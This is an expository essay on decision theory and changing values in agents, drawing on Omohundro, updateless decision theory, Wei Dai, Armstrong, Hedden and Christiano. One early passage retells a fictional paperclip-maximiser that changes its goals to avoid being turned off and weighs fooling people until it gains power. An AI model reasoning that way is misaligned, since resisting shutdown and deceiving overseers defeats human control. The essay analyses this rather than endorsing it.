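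In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the first utility function sets the standard for everything that follows only because the first agent is the one choosing. If the model starts with the present self instead, the present self's utility function becomes the first one, and the ancestor's becomes one of the changes to refuse. Paul Christiano later imagined a creature whose goals change daily. By Omohundro's argument, it would have reason each day to prevent the next change but no reason to undo the previous one.

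The ancestor's reason to resist change therefore doesn't give its successor a reason to change back, because the successor no longer has the ancestor's ranking. But this doesn't show that the successor's values are good. Someone raised to hate outsiders has the same reason to stay hateful that a generous ancestor would have had to stay generous. An agent that resists changing back may be protecting values that are much better or much worse than its ancestor's.

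Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, tell a story in which the successor knows exactly what its ancestor's goals were but doesn't want them back. A machine that cares only about paperclips realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably know this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It later gives a third of the weight to humanity in general. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if it had kept its original goals and been turned off.

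The machine becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips. It no longer wants to, but it realises that its past self would have preferred to fool people until it had this power and then use it. Its past self might also have hidden a mechanism to restore the old utility function. The machine remembers being too unintelligent to build one, but its past self might have given it false memories, so it spends a lot of computing power searching for the mechanism. It even considers destroying itself to avoid becoming a paperclip maximiser again, and decides against it only because the risk seems too low.

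Miller and colleagues conclude that the changed machine wouldn't want to change back, so the ancestor could restore its values only by force or trickery. They expect many such agents to take precautions against their own past selves. These precautions make changing less attractive, and other agents will be slower to trust a change that might reverse itself. In this fictional story, the ancestor deliberately chose the machine's present values for the sake of paperclips, but that gives the machine no reason to maximise paperclips now.

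An ancestor can secure some lasting influence if it acts before the change. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each agreeing to value both products equally. A third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that war would leave 40 of each product, while giving in would leave 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half the weight on each product, war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 50, so the allies give in. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, after agreeing to two changes that were each an improvement by its values at the time.

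It could have prevented this with a safeguard. When it began to value thumbtacks, it could have given itself an enormous aversion to any later change that would do worse by its original values. By those values war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 0, so it would have refused to give in. If it added a similar safeguard with every change, it would accept only changes that were improvements by every utility function it had ever had. Other machines might trust it less, since its new commitments would depend on its old goals.

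With this safeguard, the successor follows the ancestor's ranking because its own present utility function includes the aversion. The aversion only governs further changes of values, so the machine can still trade paperclips for thumbtacks in everyday decisions. In the grain store example, an ancestor that installed such a safeguard could have stopped its successor from narrowing its concern further. If the ancestor installed no safeguard, Omohundro's argument gives the successor no reason to behave as though one existed.

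### Were our ancestors' changed values a loss?

People had already argued online in 2010 about whether it matters if a whole civilisation's values change. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that human values have always evolved and will continue to. The economist Robin Hanson, who later developed a theory of cultural drift, agreed that it was acceptable, "if not ideal", for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. The online writer Vladimir Nesov called this attitude "value deathism". He compared it to the way people who believe they can't avoid death persuade themselves that death is good, or that it isn't real. He argued that we could lose something when values change even if we can't prevent the change. If our descendants want different things, they won't shape the future by our values, so it will be worse by our values than it could have been.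 He thought this was equally true of gradual and sudden change.

Some of the replies were about feasibility. One commenter said that a person who wants to square the circle should stop wanting to on learning that it is impossible. That may be good advice about where to direct effort, but the person would still have failed to get what they originally wanted. Another commenter said that it would be wonderful to be undisputed ruler of the universe, but that he didn't even try. This is a better objection to Nesov's call for courage, because something can be a real loss by a person's values without being worth preventing. It doesn't show that there is no loss, and Hanson may have agreed that there was one, since he had said "not ideal".

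Hanson's comparison raises a harder problem for Nesov. A medieval monk might have wanted above all for people in later centuries to worship as he did. Later people came to want other things, so the world satisfies his wish less well than it might have. Nesov's argument applies to the monk's values as much as to ours, so if a change in our descendants' values would be a loss for us, the change that produced our values was a loss for him.

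We may differ from the monk partly because we hold different beliefs. One commenter said that his ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest but would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. If so, they lose nothing when we approve of it, just as the early self in the grain store example loses nothing when a messenger's report changes its plan. But the monk might have kept his wish even after learning everything we know. To the extent that he would have, Nesov should say that his loss was real.

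Nesov can say this without contradiction, because our loss would be a loss by our values, while the monk's was a loss by his. It doesn't follow that we have any reason to undo the monk's loss. Restoring his values would satisfy his ranking but not ours, which is the kind of loss Nesov wants us to resist. We might have another reason to consider the monk's wishes, such as a promise or a belief that he was wise, but Nesov's argument doesn't supply one.

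A commenter asked Nesov whether coming to value sex at puberty had made him worse off, and whether he would now remove that value. An eight-year-old might have been appalled by the prospect and prevented the change if he could, but few adults would want to undo it. Nesov can grant that the child had a reason to prevent the change and that the adult has no reason to reverse it.

For the same reason, Hanson's comparison shouldn't reassure us. We judge the past by our own values, as our descendants will by theirs, so we may be content that the monk's hopes failed, and they may be content that ours did. We can't take comfort in their contentment unless we already care about what they will care about.

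Someone might instead hold that the loss of anyone's values is bad. Unlike Nesov's own view, this would give us a reason to compensate the monk. But restoring the monk's values would mean losing ours, and the monk's religion had itself replaced the values of earlier people. Concern for everyone's lost values therefore favours some compromise between all the stages of a lineage over giving control to any one of them.

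The dispute also depended on what counts as "our values". One commenter wanted future decisions to go to whoever had seen what the future was really like. His descendants could then disagree with him about a great deal without his losing anything. Nesov, too, meant more than people's current opinions. He thought that a person could learn more, look back and see that he should have chosen differently, and he expected undirected change to make things worse. On this view, how much the ancestor in the grain store example lost depends on how its concern narrowed. It lost little or nothing if it would have endorsed the narrowing after learning more, but its loss was real if long affection for one people wore away its wider concern. Even then, the present self can't treat that loss as its own.

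## Freezing or rewinding values: Wei Dai's problem of 2011

### A coin that has already landed

Omohundro's argument gives an agent no reason to return to values it used to have. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, might provide one. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, even after it learns which situation it is in. If the agent should still act on its earlier judgment, perhaps it should also return to its earlier preferences.

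*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents the puzzle that best shows how UDT works. A being called Omega never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You knew nothing about the game beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also asked readers to ignore any parallel world where the coin landed heads and another version of you collected the money.

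Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that has seen the coin land tails and updated its probabilities does a different sum. It gives tails a probability of 1 and heads a probability of 0, so paying is worth −$100 and it refuses. It wants money exactly as much as it did before, and only its probabilities have changed. If it had known about the game in advance, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, much as Strotz arranged to take his salary in twelve payments. Nesov's agent never had that chance.

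A UDT agent pays without a contract. abramdemski and JoshuaFox, in *Updateless Decision Theory*, describe a policy as a mapping from observations to actions, and the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's prior beliefs. On a more usual rule, an agent that has observed o chooses the action a that maximises

E(U | a, o)

where E is the expected value and U the utility. A UDT agent chooses the policy π that maximises

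E(U | π)

and then does whatever π prescribes for the situation it is in. This doesn't mean ignoring evidence. The early self with the wagon of grain would still send it when the messenger reported a failed harvest, because sending the wagon after such a report was part of the best policy all along. UDT gives unusual advice only when what an agent would do in one situation affects what it gets in another.

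In Wei Dai's first version of the theory, an agent evaluates each action separately, and he found that this could go wrong. Suppose someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but also simulates what it would have chosen after the opposite result, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that evaluates its actions one at a time may take $10 because it expects its simulated counterpart to do the same, whereas an agent that chooses a whole policy takes $20 after either result.

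Many of Nesov's readers thought the agent should pay. One argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a certain situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so paying can no longer improve anyone's chances of getting $10,000. Decision theorists have a familiar way of accepting both points. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, calls it standard lore that being irrational can sometimes leave a person better off. A man known to be willing to expose his blackmailer, even though the scandal would hurt him more than paying the hush money, won't be blackmailed. But if someone threatened him anyway, exposing the blackmailer wouldn't necessarily be rational. On this view, the agent can want to be someone who pays because of the $4,950 without having a reason to pay after the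 coin has landed.

A different objection concerns the prior. One commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, the expected value of paying Omega is $4,950 × (1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000 × p. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about 33 per cent. Nesov's defenders pointed out that the agent has met Omega. But a UDT agent doesn't lower its probability for No-mega when it meets Omega, so its decision depends on how likely it thought each of them was beforehand. A separate dispute arose in the 2020s over how far back "beforehand" should go.

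*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats such cases as "cooperating with your past self" rather than as decision theory (LessWrong is the forum where UDT developed). Paying Omega differs from honouring an ancestor's wishes, even though both can be described this way, because the selves before and after the toss want money for the same person. The later self gives up $100 but nothing else it cares about. The owner of the grain store would have to cooperate with a past self that wanted the opposite of what the owner now wants.

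### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai connected UDT to changing values. People apparently care more about themselves than about others, and he asked how a designer could build an agent like that. He knew of three ways to do it.

A reward agent has a utility function that depends on what it perceives. Wei Dai's example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that tries to maximise the reward it receives through its inputs. A fixed agent has an unchanging utility function about the world as a whole. This function contains a description detailed enough to pick out the agent, and gives special weight to whoever fits the description. A narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone and decides by a variant of UDT. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, until it cares only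 about itself.

The reward agent and the narrowing agent both refuse to pay Omega, but for different reasons. To explain the reward agent's refusal, one commenter considered a simplified AIXI that believes in only two environments, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it rules out the heads environment and keeps its money. The full AIXI is harder to analyse, and the commenters disagreed about whether it can represent the problem.

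The narrowing agent still gives each result a probability of one half, because it doesn't update its probabilities. But once it has seen tails, it no longer cares about the version of itself that would have seen heads. The $10,000 would have gone to someone who is now a stranger to it, so it values the policy of paying at

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50

and refuses. Before the toss it would have valued the same policy at $4,950. If it had known about the game then, it would have changed itself to make sure that it paid. An agent that would choose, by its own standards, to change how it decides is not reflectively consistent. The fixed agent avoids this conflict because its description fits the person who sees heads as well as the person who sees tails.

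People disagree about whether to pay Omega, so someone asked Wei Dai whether there was any other objection to the reward agent. The discussion produced a case that does not involve a predictor. A machine is about to copy an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects both copies to continue his life, so he wants whichever copy makes the choice to pick the 2 units. Afterwards, the copy who chooses feels only his own pleasure, so the other copy's 2 units are worth nothing to him and he takes the 1 unit. The original egoist therefore has a selfish reason to stop being an egoist before he is copied.

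This case is more persuasive than Omega's game because both copies really exist and one of them loses the 2 units. But it gives only the original egoist a reason to change. The copy who is already choosing gains nothing by giving the pleasure away, unless he cares about the other copy or feels bound by what the original wanted.

Wei Dai thought that humans could not have begun as fixed agents, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. He suggested that selfish people are reward agents or narrowing agents, or used to be and have since turned themselves into fixed agents. One commenter objected that a brain doesn't need a description if it can simply point to itself. A computer's memory address works this way, since it refers to different data if moved to another machine. This would explain how a newborn could be selfish, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency,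 because if each copy of the egoist points to himself, the two copies still want different things. To avoid that, the pointer would have to keep referring to the same person wherever it went, which would make the egoist a fixed agent.

### Freezing, rewinding or staying inconsistent

A narrowing AI would easily decide what to do about its changing values. It would evaluate its decision procedure using that same procedure, and it would foresee that further observations would make it stop caring about people it cares about now. So it would turn itself into a fixed agent with a permanent copy of its present values. This is Omohundro's argument, except that the threat to the agent's values comes from its own experience.

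Wei Dai thought a human might reach a different conclusion. A person could decide that he should never have let observations change his values, and correct the mistake by rewinding those values.

Suppose a narrowing agent saw Omega's coin land tails yesterday and hasn't yet answered, and will play the same game with a new coin tomorrow. The table shows how much the agent, after seeing each game's coin land tails, would value the policy of paying in that game.

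| What the agent does today | Yesterday's coin | Tomorrow's coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$50, refuses | −$50, refuses |
| Freezes its values | −$50, refuses | $4,950, pays |
| Rewinds, then freezes | $4,950, pays | $4,950, pays |

An agent that freezes its values will keep caring about both of the people it might become tomorrow. But by the time it freezes, it has already stopped caring about the person it would have been if yesterday's coin had landed heads, and only rewinding would restore that concern. By the agent's present values, rewinding would only lose it $100 over yesterday's coin, so it freezes.

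If the agent rewinds to before its first observation, it is no longer selfish. It narrowed its concern only by excluding people who hadn't seen what it had seen, and before it had seen anything, it excluded nobody. This result depends on Wei Dai's choice to have the agent start out caring about everyone. If it had started out caring only about beetles, complete rewinding would have made it care only about beetles again. It also isn't clear that people start out impartial. One commenter suggested that infants first form the concept of a person, then learn concern for themselves and concern for others at different rates, depending on how readily they catch other people's emotions. If so, rewinding a person to before this learning would remove their altruism along with their selfishness.

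Wei Dai also considered a third possibility, that people might keep their "irrational" way of deciding. Someone could justify this by saying he values a way of deciding that isn't too alien. He would go on refusing Omega while accepting that he would have wanted to pay if asked earlier. He would be inconsistent, but not necessarily mistaken about what he wants. Wei Dai didn't choose between the three possibilities. Paul Christiano later answered him by treating the earlier selves as separate agents.

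He also left open how a person could judge that his values should never have changed. An AI of the kind he described can judge only by its current decision theory, but he wrote that humans judge themselves by something mysterious called "normativity" or "philosophy". He didn't say what this was or why anyone should trust it. The two selves' values can't settle the question, because each self would reach the opposite answer by its own values, as in the grain store example.

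UDT can't settle the question either, because it specifies which probabilities an agent should use to evaluate its policies but takes the agent's utility function as given. The narrowing agent decides updatelessly and still refuses. UDT would support rewinding only with a separate argument that an agent should defer to its ancestor, by carrying out the policy that looked best by its earlier *values* as well as its earlier probabilities.

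A symmetrical version of Omega's game comes closer to providing one. In this version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the opposite result. An agent that pays in both cases ends up with $9,900 either way. A narrowing agent refuses in both cases and ends up with nothing, so whichever self it becomes is worse off, by that self's own narrow values, than if it had never narrowed. That self has a selfish reason to regret the narrowing, but still no selfish reason to pay now, unless it believes that it and its counterpart would make the same choice. In Nesov's original game, the self that sees tails has no such regret, because paying would only lose it $100 so that someone else could have gained.

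### Natural selection as the driver

When a reader suggested that evolution explains selfishness, Wei Dai agreed that evolution had probably made people selfish. He wanted to know how the selfishness works and what it implies about the values people should have. In 2010 another LessWrong writer, Silas Barta, had used decision theory to explain how natural selection produced moral motives.

Barta began with a case derived from one in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, in which a man stranded in the desert promises a passing driver a reward for taking him home. Once home, the man has no selfish reason to pay, so a driver who can tell what he will do leaves him in the desert. In Barta's version the driver is Omega, who says nothing and rescues the hitchhiker only if it predicts that he will later give it one cent. Every hitchhiker who survives therefore pays, though by then he has already been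 rescued and gains nothing more by paying.

Barta compared natural selection to the driver. People exist today because their ancestors raised children, often at great sacrifice. A mind that cared only about its own comfort, and did only what would benefit it later, would seldom have been passed on.

The minds that got through were disposed to care for their children anyway, just as the hitchhikers who get out of the desert are disposed to pay. Barta thought many moral intuitions arose this way. In experiments, people often still call an act wrong after the experimenter has removed every bad consequence they can name, and say only that they know it is wrong. Barta took this as a sign that they were recognising a good policy that brings no later benefit, rather than just making excuses.

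He went further and suggested that parents might ultimately care only about themselves, while using a way of deciding that had survived natural selection. He preferred this explanation because he thought it assumed less than saying that parents value their children. Several readers were unconvinced, since natural selection could simply have produced parents who love their children, and such parents need no unusual decision theory to look after them. Another reader pointed out that an organism can also get through a filter by deceiving whatever applies it, as organisms that fake signals do.

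The comparison also fails on what seems to be the hitchhiker's strongest reason to pay, which is that he would still be in the desert if he were someone who wouldn't. A woman who neglects her children doesn't thereby cause her own parents to have neglected her. Her choice might be evidence about dispositions she shares with them, but natural selection didn't make her birth depend on a prediction of that choice.

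Could she still owe something for the motives she inherited? The hitchhiker received a benefit, unlike the person who pays Omega after tails, and the driver wanted something in return. Natural selection has no wants and no ranking of outcomes for a descendant to adopt, and nobody can return the benefit or let it down. Madison thought that people who benefit from an improvement should carry out the will of the dead who made it, but natural selection has no will to carry out. Saying that it "wants" us to have as many descendants as possible only describes which traits tend to spread. The woman's parents and grandparents did have wishes, and she may owe them something for raising her. That debt would depend on what they did and wanted, and she would owe it even if natural selection had played no part in making them kind.

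An ancestor that could predict its successor would be much more like the driver. Suppose the early self in the grain store example would have burned the granary if it had foreseen a successor that would choose Keep. On the present self's scale, a policy of choosing Keep might then yield −5, because there would be no granary, while a policy of choosing Restore would yield 0. Under UDT, the present self should therefore choose Restore for the sake of its own values, even though the granary is already standing. This gives it a reason to follow the ancestor's ranking without sharing it, but only because the ancestor could foresee the choice and made the granary depend on it. Few real ancestors could foresee such a choice, and an ancestor that left its store to whoever came next did not make the store depend on it.

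### Armstrong on what selfishness means

Freezing selfish values requires knowing what they are. Armstrong (2011) proposed a decision theory for agents that don't know which of several possible people they are, and in 2014 he argued that selfishness has no single meaning for such agents.

He imagined a machine that tosses a coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each person, without knowing the result, can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should a selfish person pay for it?

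One selfish person reasons that if the coin landed heads, the machine might have created somebody else instead of him, and he doesn't care what happens in a world where he doesn't exist. He gives a probability of 0.25 to heads without him, 0.25 to heads with him and 0.5 to tails. If the coupon costs x pounds, buying it is worth

0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

so he buys it for anything under about 67 pence. Another selfish person sees no real difference between existing himself and being replaced by an exact copy. He counts the loss whenever the coin lands heads, so buying is worth

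0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

and he stops at 50 pence.

Armstrong held that both buyers are selfish and neither is making a mistake. In ordinary life, a selfish person cares about a single future self who develops gradually from the present one. That leaves open what he wants in worlds where people are copied, and the two buyers have extended everyday selfishness to those worlds in different ways.

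A commenter, lackofcheese, questioned whether the buyer should stop at 50 pence. Suppose the two possible people are Jack and Roger, and the buyer will soon learn which he is. If he ignores worlds without him once he knows his name, he will pay up to 67 pence, whichever name he learns. It seems odd to refuse a price now when he knows he will accept it later. Armstrong replied that this buyer combines two different ways of valuing worlds, and that the combination isn't a proper utility function. Someone who consistently cares about his exact counterpart will not raise his price when he learns his name.

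Armstrong did think that some kinds of selfishness fail by their own standards. An agent that cares about all its future selves, like the egoist facing the copying machine, wants its copies to help each other. But if each copy then cares only about its own future, they become rivals. The original would therefore want its copies to have different selfish values from its own, because that would better serve what it cares about now. It could avoid the problem by deciding updatelessly, binding itself in advance, or valuing all its copies equally.

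Armstrong also thought that which past and future people an agent counts as itself depends on what the agent values. In a traditional puzzle about identity, a student becomes a lawyer and then an old woman who remembers her legal career but not her student days. The student may care about all three, while the old woman cares only about the lawyer and herself. He called this inelegant but not ridiculous. If he is right, the old woman makes no error when she gives the student's wishes no weight, and no fact about identity can oblige her to rewind her values to the student's.

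This removes one possible reason for rewinding, but it also makes freezing harder. If a person's selfish values don't cover copying machines or unrealised coin tosses, a faithful copy of those values won't cover them either. He has to decide how to extend those values before he can become a fixed agent, and the values themselves don't determine how.

### Wei Dai's return to the problem

Wei Dai returned to the problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), where he put it first in a list of unsolved puzzles. He wrote that indexical values, which depend on who the agent is, are not reflectively consistent. UDT avoids the difficulty only by assuming that agents don't have such values. Its utility function assigns numbers to whole histories of the world, without taking into account which person in a history is the agent. Humans do seem to have indexical values,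 and Wei Dai still didn't know what they should do about them. He called most of the problems on his list "wide open", and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

Some of his readers thought this problem had an answer. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so people who don't are being irrational. She compared them to people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer, and expected rational agents to settle both kinds of conflict by negotiating with themselves. This works well for an egoist who hasn't yet entered the copying machine, but less well for a copy who has already come out and is choosing between 1 unit for himself and 2 for the other copy, because the other copy has nothing to offer him.

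Another reader proposed that an agent that might be either an original or a copy should serve the original's interests or, if the original no longer existed, those of the successor the original would have named. Copies would then agree with each other because an ancestor would have authority over all of them. The reader offered this as a way to make selfish values consistent, but consistency alone doesn't favour the original, since the copies would agree just as well if they all served the most recent copy.

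As a third reader noticed, an agent can be inconsistent without being selfish. Suppose Omega's game is played for a charity's money and the agent cares about everyone equally. If the agent updates its probabilities after seeing tails, it still refuses to pay, because the charity would lose $100 and gain nothing. So an agent that rewound its values to complete impartiality would pay only if it also stopped updating.

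Wei Dai also had a reason to doubt that inconsistent agents would always want to become UDT agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. UDT agents can cooperate with each other because they expect to reason alike. If a few agents who consider only what their choices cause are unrecognized among many UDT agents, they can defect against partners who cooperate and come out ahead. These agents would not want to become UDT agents, so if a way of deciding is a mistake only when the agent would choose to correct it, they are not making a mistake in that population.

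More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT, do keep their way of deciding. These results bear on freezing values but not on rewinding them.

One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that agents could agree to cooperate before they know their own values. An agent that has just woken up, and hasn't yet looked at the world or at its own utility function, could commit to cooperating with every other agent in the same position, and only then read its utility function. The participant expected such wide cooperation to leave each agent better off on average, whatever its utility function turned out to be. However, no human has ever been in that position, and someone who already knows his values may find that he would lose more from the agreement than he would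 gain. He would need some reason to keep a promise he never made.

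## Earlier selves as separate agents: arguments from 2015 onwards

Wei Dai's narrowing agent seems defective because its later self works against its earlier one. If the two selves were different people, it wouldn't be odd for them to want different things. Some philosophers and AI researchers think they should be seen that way, which would remove one reason for rewinding.

### Hedden on time-slices

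In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), the philosopher Brian Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who keeps changing his mind about how to interpret quantum mechanics. He favours one interpretation at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a conference hall full of physicists who disagree in the same way does not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. On this view, physicists who had the same evidence would also have to agree, so the contrast need not mean that a person has to agree with himself over time in a way that he needn't agree with his colleagues.

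A time-slice is a person at a single moment. Hedden, who calls his view time-slice rationality, holds that for questions about what is rational, the relationship between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relationship between time-slices of two people. More precisely, he claims that what you ought to think now doesn't depend directly on what you think at other times, so your past can matter only through its effects on your present mind, such as memories. He also claims that your beliefs about what you thought at other times should play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about what other people think.

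One argument for treating earlier selves as separate agents uses a teletransporter. The machine vaporises a woman in New York and creates two exact duplicates of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as either of them. But if the Los Angeles duplicate then learns something new, we can work out what she ought to believe from her evidence without first deciding whether she is the woman from New York. Hedden concludes that rationality doesn't depend on personal identity. He also argues that being rational means thinking sensibly from your own perspective, which consists of your present mental states.

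An earlier self can still be worth listening to. Hedden proposes that people should defer to the beliefs of anyone they consider an expert, which sometimes includes their own past or future selves. If you know that ten years ago you believed you were eating cereal, you should believe that you were, because you were well placed to know. If you expect that tonight you will be drunk and sure you can drive, you shouldn't now believe that you will be able to. The owner of the grain store could trust its ancestor about old famines for the same reason it could trust any well-placed stranger.

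Hedden's paper covers only beliefs and leaves preferences for later work. If the view also applies to preferences, an ancestor's ranking matters to the present self only as another agent's would. It may still matter a lot, since people keep promises to each other, repay favours and sometimes carry out the wishes of dead strangers. If the owner of the grain store would respect a dead neighbour's wishes about the grain, it has no excuse for ignoring similar wishes of its ancestor. But it would need the same kind of reason to adopt the ancestor's whole ranking as to adopt a stranger's.

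If moral views are beliefs, and Fickle Frank's earlier and later selves hold different ones on the same evidence, then on Hedden's view at least one self is irrational. His view doesn't favour the later self. If the selves merely want different things, nothing in the paper implies that either has made a mistake.

### When two selves defeat each other

Elsewhere Hedden gives Parfit's Russian nobleman a different choice. The man will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he is a leftist and can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be a rightist and can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to make its own donation whatever the other does. But if both donate, the gifts cancel out, and both selves would have preferred to keep the money.

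This is a prisoner's dilemma between two stages of one life. Many philosophers say players who both defect are not irrational, and Hedden says the same of the Russian's two selves. In his view, only a decision someone makes at a particular time can be rational or irrational, and no one decides for both selves unless the young man can control what the old man will do. If he can, he ought to sign the contract and make sure the old man gives nothing. Otherwise, both selves may act rationally and still waste the money.

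Hedden gives a similar answer to a well-known argument about beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks rain is 75 per cent likely if the wind changes, but will think it only 65 per cent likely once she learns the wind has changed. A bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that each seem fair when offered but together cost her $5 whatever happens. Many philosophers take such a guaranteed loss as proof that she is irrational. Hedden replies that this assumes its conclusion, because separate people can also make a set of choices that is sure to leave them all worse off.

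Against Hedden, Podgorski (2016) argues that reasoning takes time, so some standards must apply to the whole process. Hedden replied that such standards might exist but would have to derive from standards for single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) also argues for at least one requirement that extends over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Someone who has decided to take a degree, for example, must at some point choose a subject.

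Philosophers also disagree about how an agent should treat evidence it has lost. In one of Hedden's examples, a fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches the city of Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. Anyone who goes by sea has the memory of the voyage replaced, on arrival, with a memory of crossing the mountains. A traveller who crosses the mountains is sure of it on the way, but Hedden thinks he should be only 50 per cent confident once he arrives, because he would then have the same memory either way. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that an agent should keep beliefs that its earlier evidence supported, even if its present evidence no longer does, because dropping them would predictably make its beliefs less accurate.

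Schwarz's principle might help an ancestor whose successor has forgotten the reasons for a belief they once shared, but it wouldn't help one whose successor has stopped wanting what the ancestor wanted. The requirement to fill in plans doesn't help in the second case either, because the successor may no longer have the plan.

### A creature that changes at midnight

In *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to changing goals. He imagined a creature that pursues its goals rationally all day but gets completely new ones every midnight. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday perhaps something else.

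Monday's creature knows that its successor will abandon the art, so it should plan for this and would probably stop the change if it could, for the reasons Omohundro gave. But Tuesday's creature isn't irrational to work on joy instead. Christiano says it has no special reason to "wind back the clock" and return to Monday's projects. He thinks that having the same body as Monday's creature makes no difference to what it should do, and that whether we call the creature one agent or a series of agents is a matter of wording.

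Even if the creature's instability is a flaw that it ought to correct, it need not return to its earlier goals to do so. Christiano accepts that an unstable agent wants to change itself, since that is what being unstable means here. On Tuesday, however, it wants to prevent its goals from changing on Wednesday, and it could do that by keeping Tuesday's goals for ever. Returning to Monday's goals would make it just as stable, but it would have to give up what it now wants.

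### The bell and the two cities

Christiano thinks that people change in a similar way without noticing, and uses himself as an example. At 7 a.m. he believes there is a 50 per cent chance that a bell will ring at 8. If he had to stub his toe either in the world where it rings or in the world where it doesn't, he wouldn't care which. At 8.01, having heard the bell, he would much prefer that the version of himself in the silent world had stubbed his toe.

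Christiano then changes the example so that both outcomes are real, because in the original it seems natural to say that the agent cared about himself all along and has just learned which world is real. At 7 a.m. a machine copies the agent and sends one copy to a city where the bell will ring and the other to a city where it won't. Until a copy hears the bell or the silence, he doesn't know which he is and is indifferent between the two. Once he hears the bell, he cares far more about the copy in his own city.

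Paul might still have cared about himself all along and merely been unsure which copy he was. But Christiano asks us to consider him just before the copying, when he knows everything that is about to happen and cares about both copies. Some time between then and the bell, he stops caring much about one of them, although the earlier Paul already knew everything relevant.

Christiano doubts that there is any fact about which copy is "really" him, though a critic could insist that Paul was always going to become one particular copy and cared only about that one. Christiano says the dispute makes little practical difference. Either his preferences change, or they stay fixed on "the real me" while the meaning of that phrase changes. In both cases, the earlier Paul would want the copies to help each other, and the later copies would be reluctant.

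Rationality doesn't require any of this. Other minds might care equally about everyone, or about all their copies. Christiano would still give up $1 so that the copy in the other city could have $2 to spend on improving the world, because it doesn't matter to him which of them does the good. The original bell case is harder, because only one of the two worlds exists. People disagree about whether someone who wants to help others should keep caring about those who would have lived in the other world. Some care more if the outcome was a matter of chance than if it was a logical fact they didn't yet know.

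### Transparent Newcomb

Christiano's main application is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which you can see inside two boxes prepared by a predictor and may take one or both. The small box always contains $1,000. The big box contains $10,000 if the predictor expected you to leave the small box alone whatever you saw in the big one, and otherwise it is empty. If the predictor never makes a mistake, a policy of always leaving the small box earns $10,000, while a policy of always taking both earns $1,000.

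| Policy | Before looking | After seeing an empty big box |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the small box | $10,000 | $0 |
| Take the small box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Before looking, you would want to commit to leaving the small box. Once you see that the big box is empty, leaving the small one gains you nothing and costs you $1,000. If you follow UDT, you leave it anyway.

Christiano thinks this disagreement is better understood as being about what you want than about how to make decisions. At first you care about every version of yourself that might exist, in proportion to its probability. When you see that the box is empty, you stop caring about the versions who would have seen a full one. Like Tuesday's creature, you then have no reason of your own to prevent what your earlier self would regard as a disaster. But your change, unlike the creature's, was caused by information, so you could have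 avoided it by keeping your eyes shut.

The conflict becomes sharper if the predictor works by simulating you. There are then three of you: one in a simulation with a full box, one in a simulation with an empty box, and one in the real world. If you see an empty box, you may be in the simulation, and refusing the $1,000 might win $10,000 for the real person. But if you are selfish, you no longer care about that person, and you do better to take the $1,000 because you may be the real one.

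One reader thought that even a selfish person should refuse the $1,000. If the predictor is always right, nobody in the real world sees an empty box and leaves the small one, so anyone who does must be in a simulation, where the money is worthless, and loses nothing by refusing. But a person who takes the $1,000 might be real and get to keep it. Refusing looks better only to someone who cares what the real person receives, whether or not he is that person, and Christiano's selfish chooser no longer cares about that.

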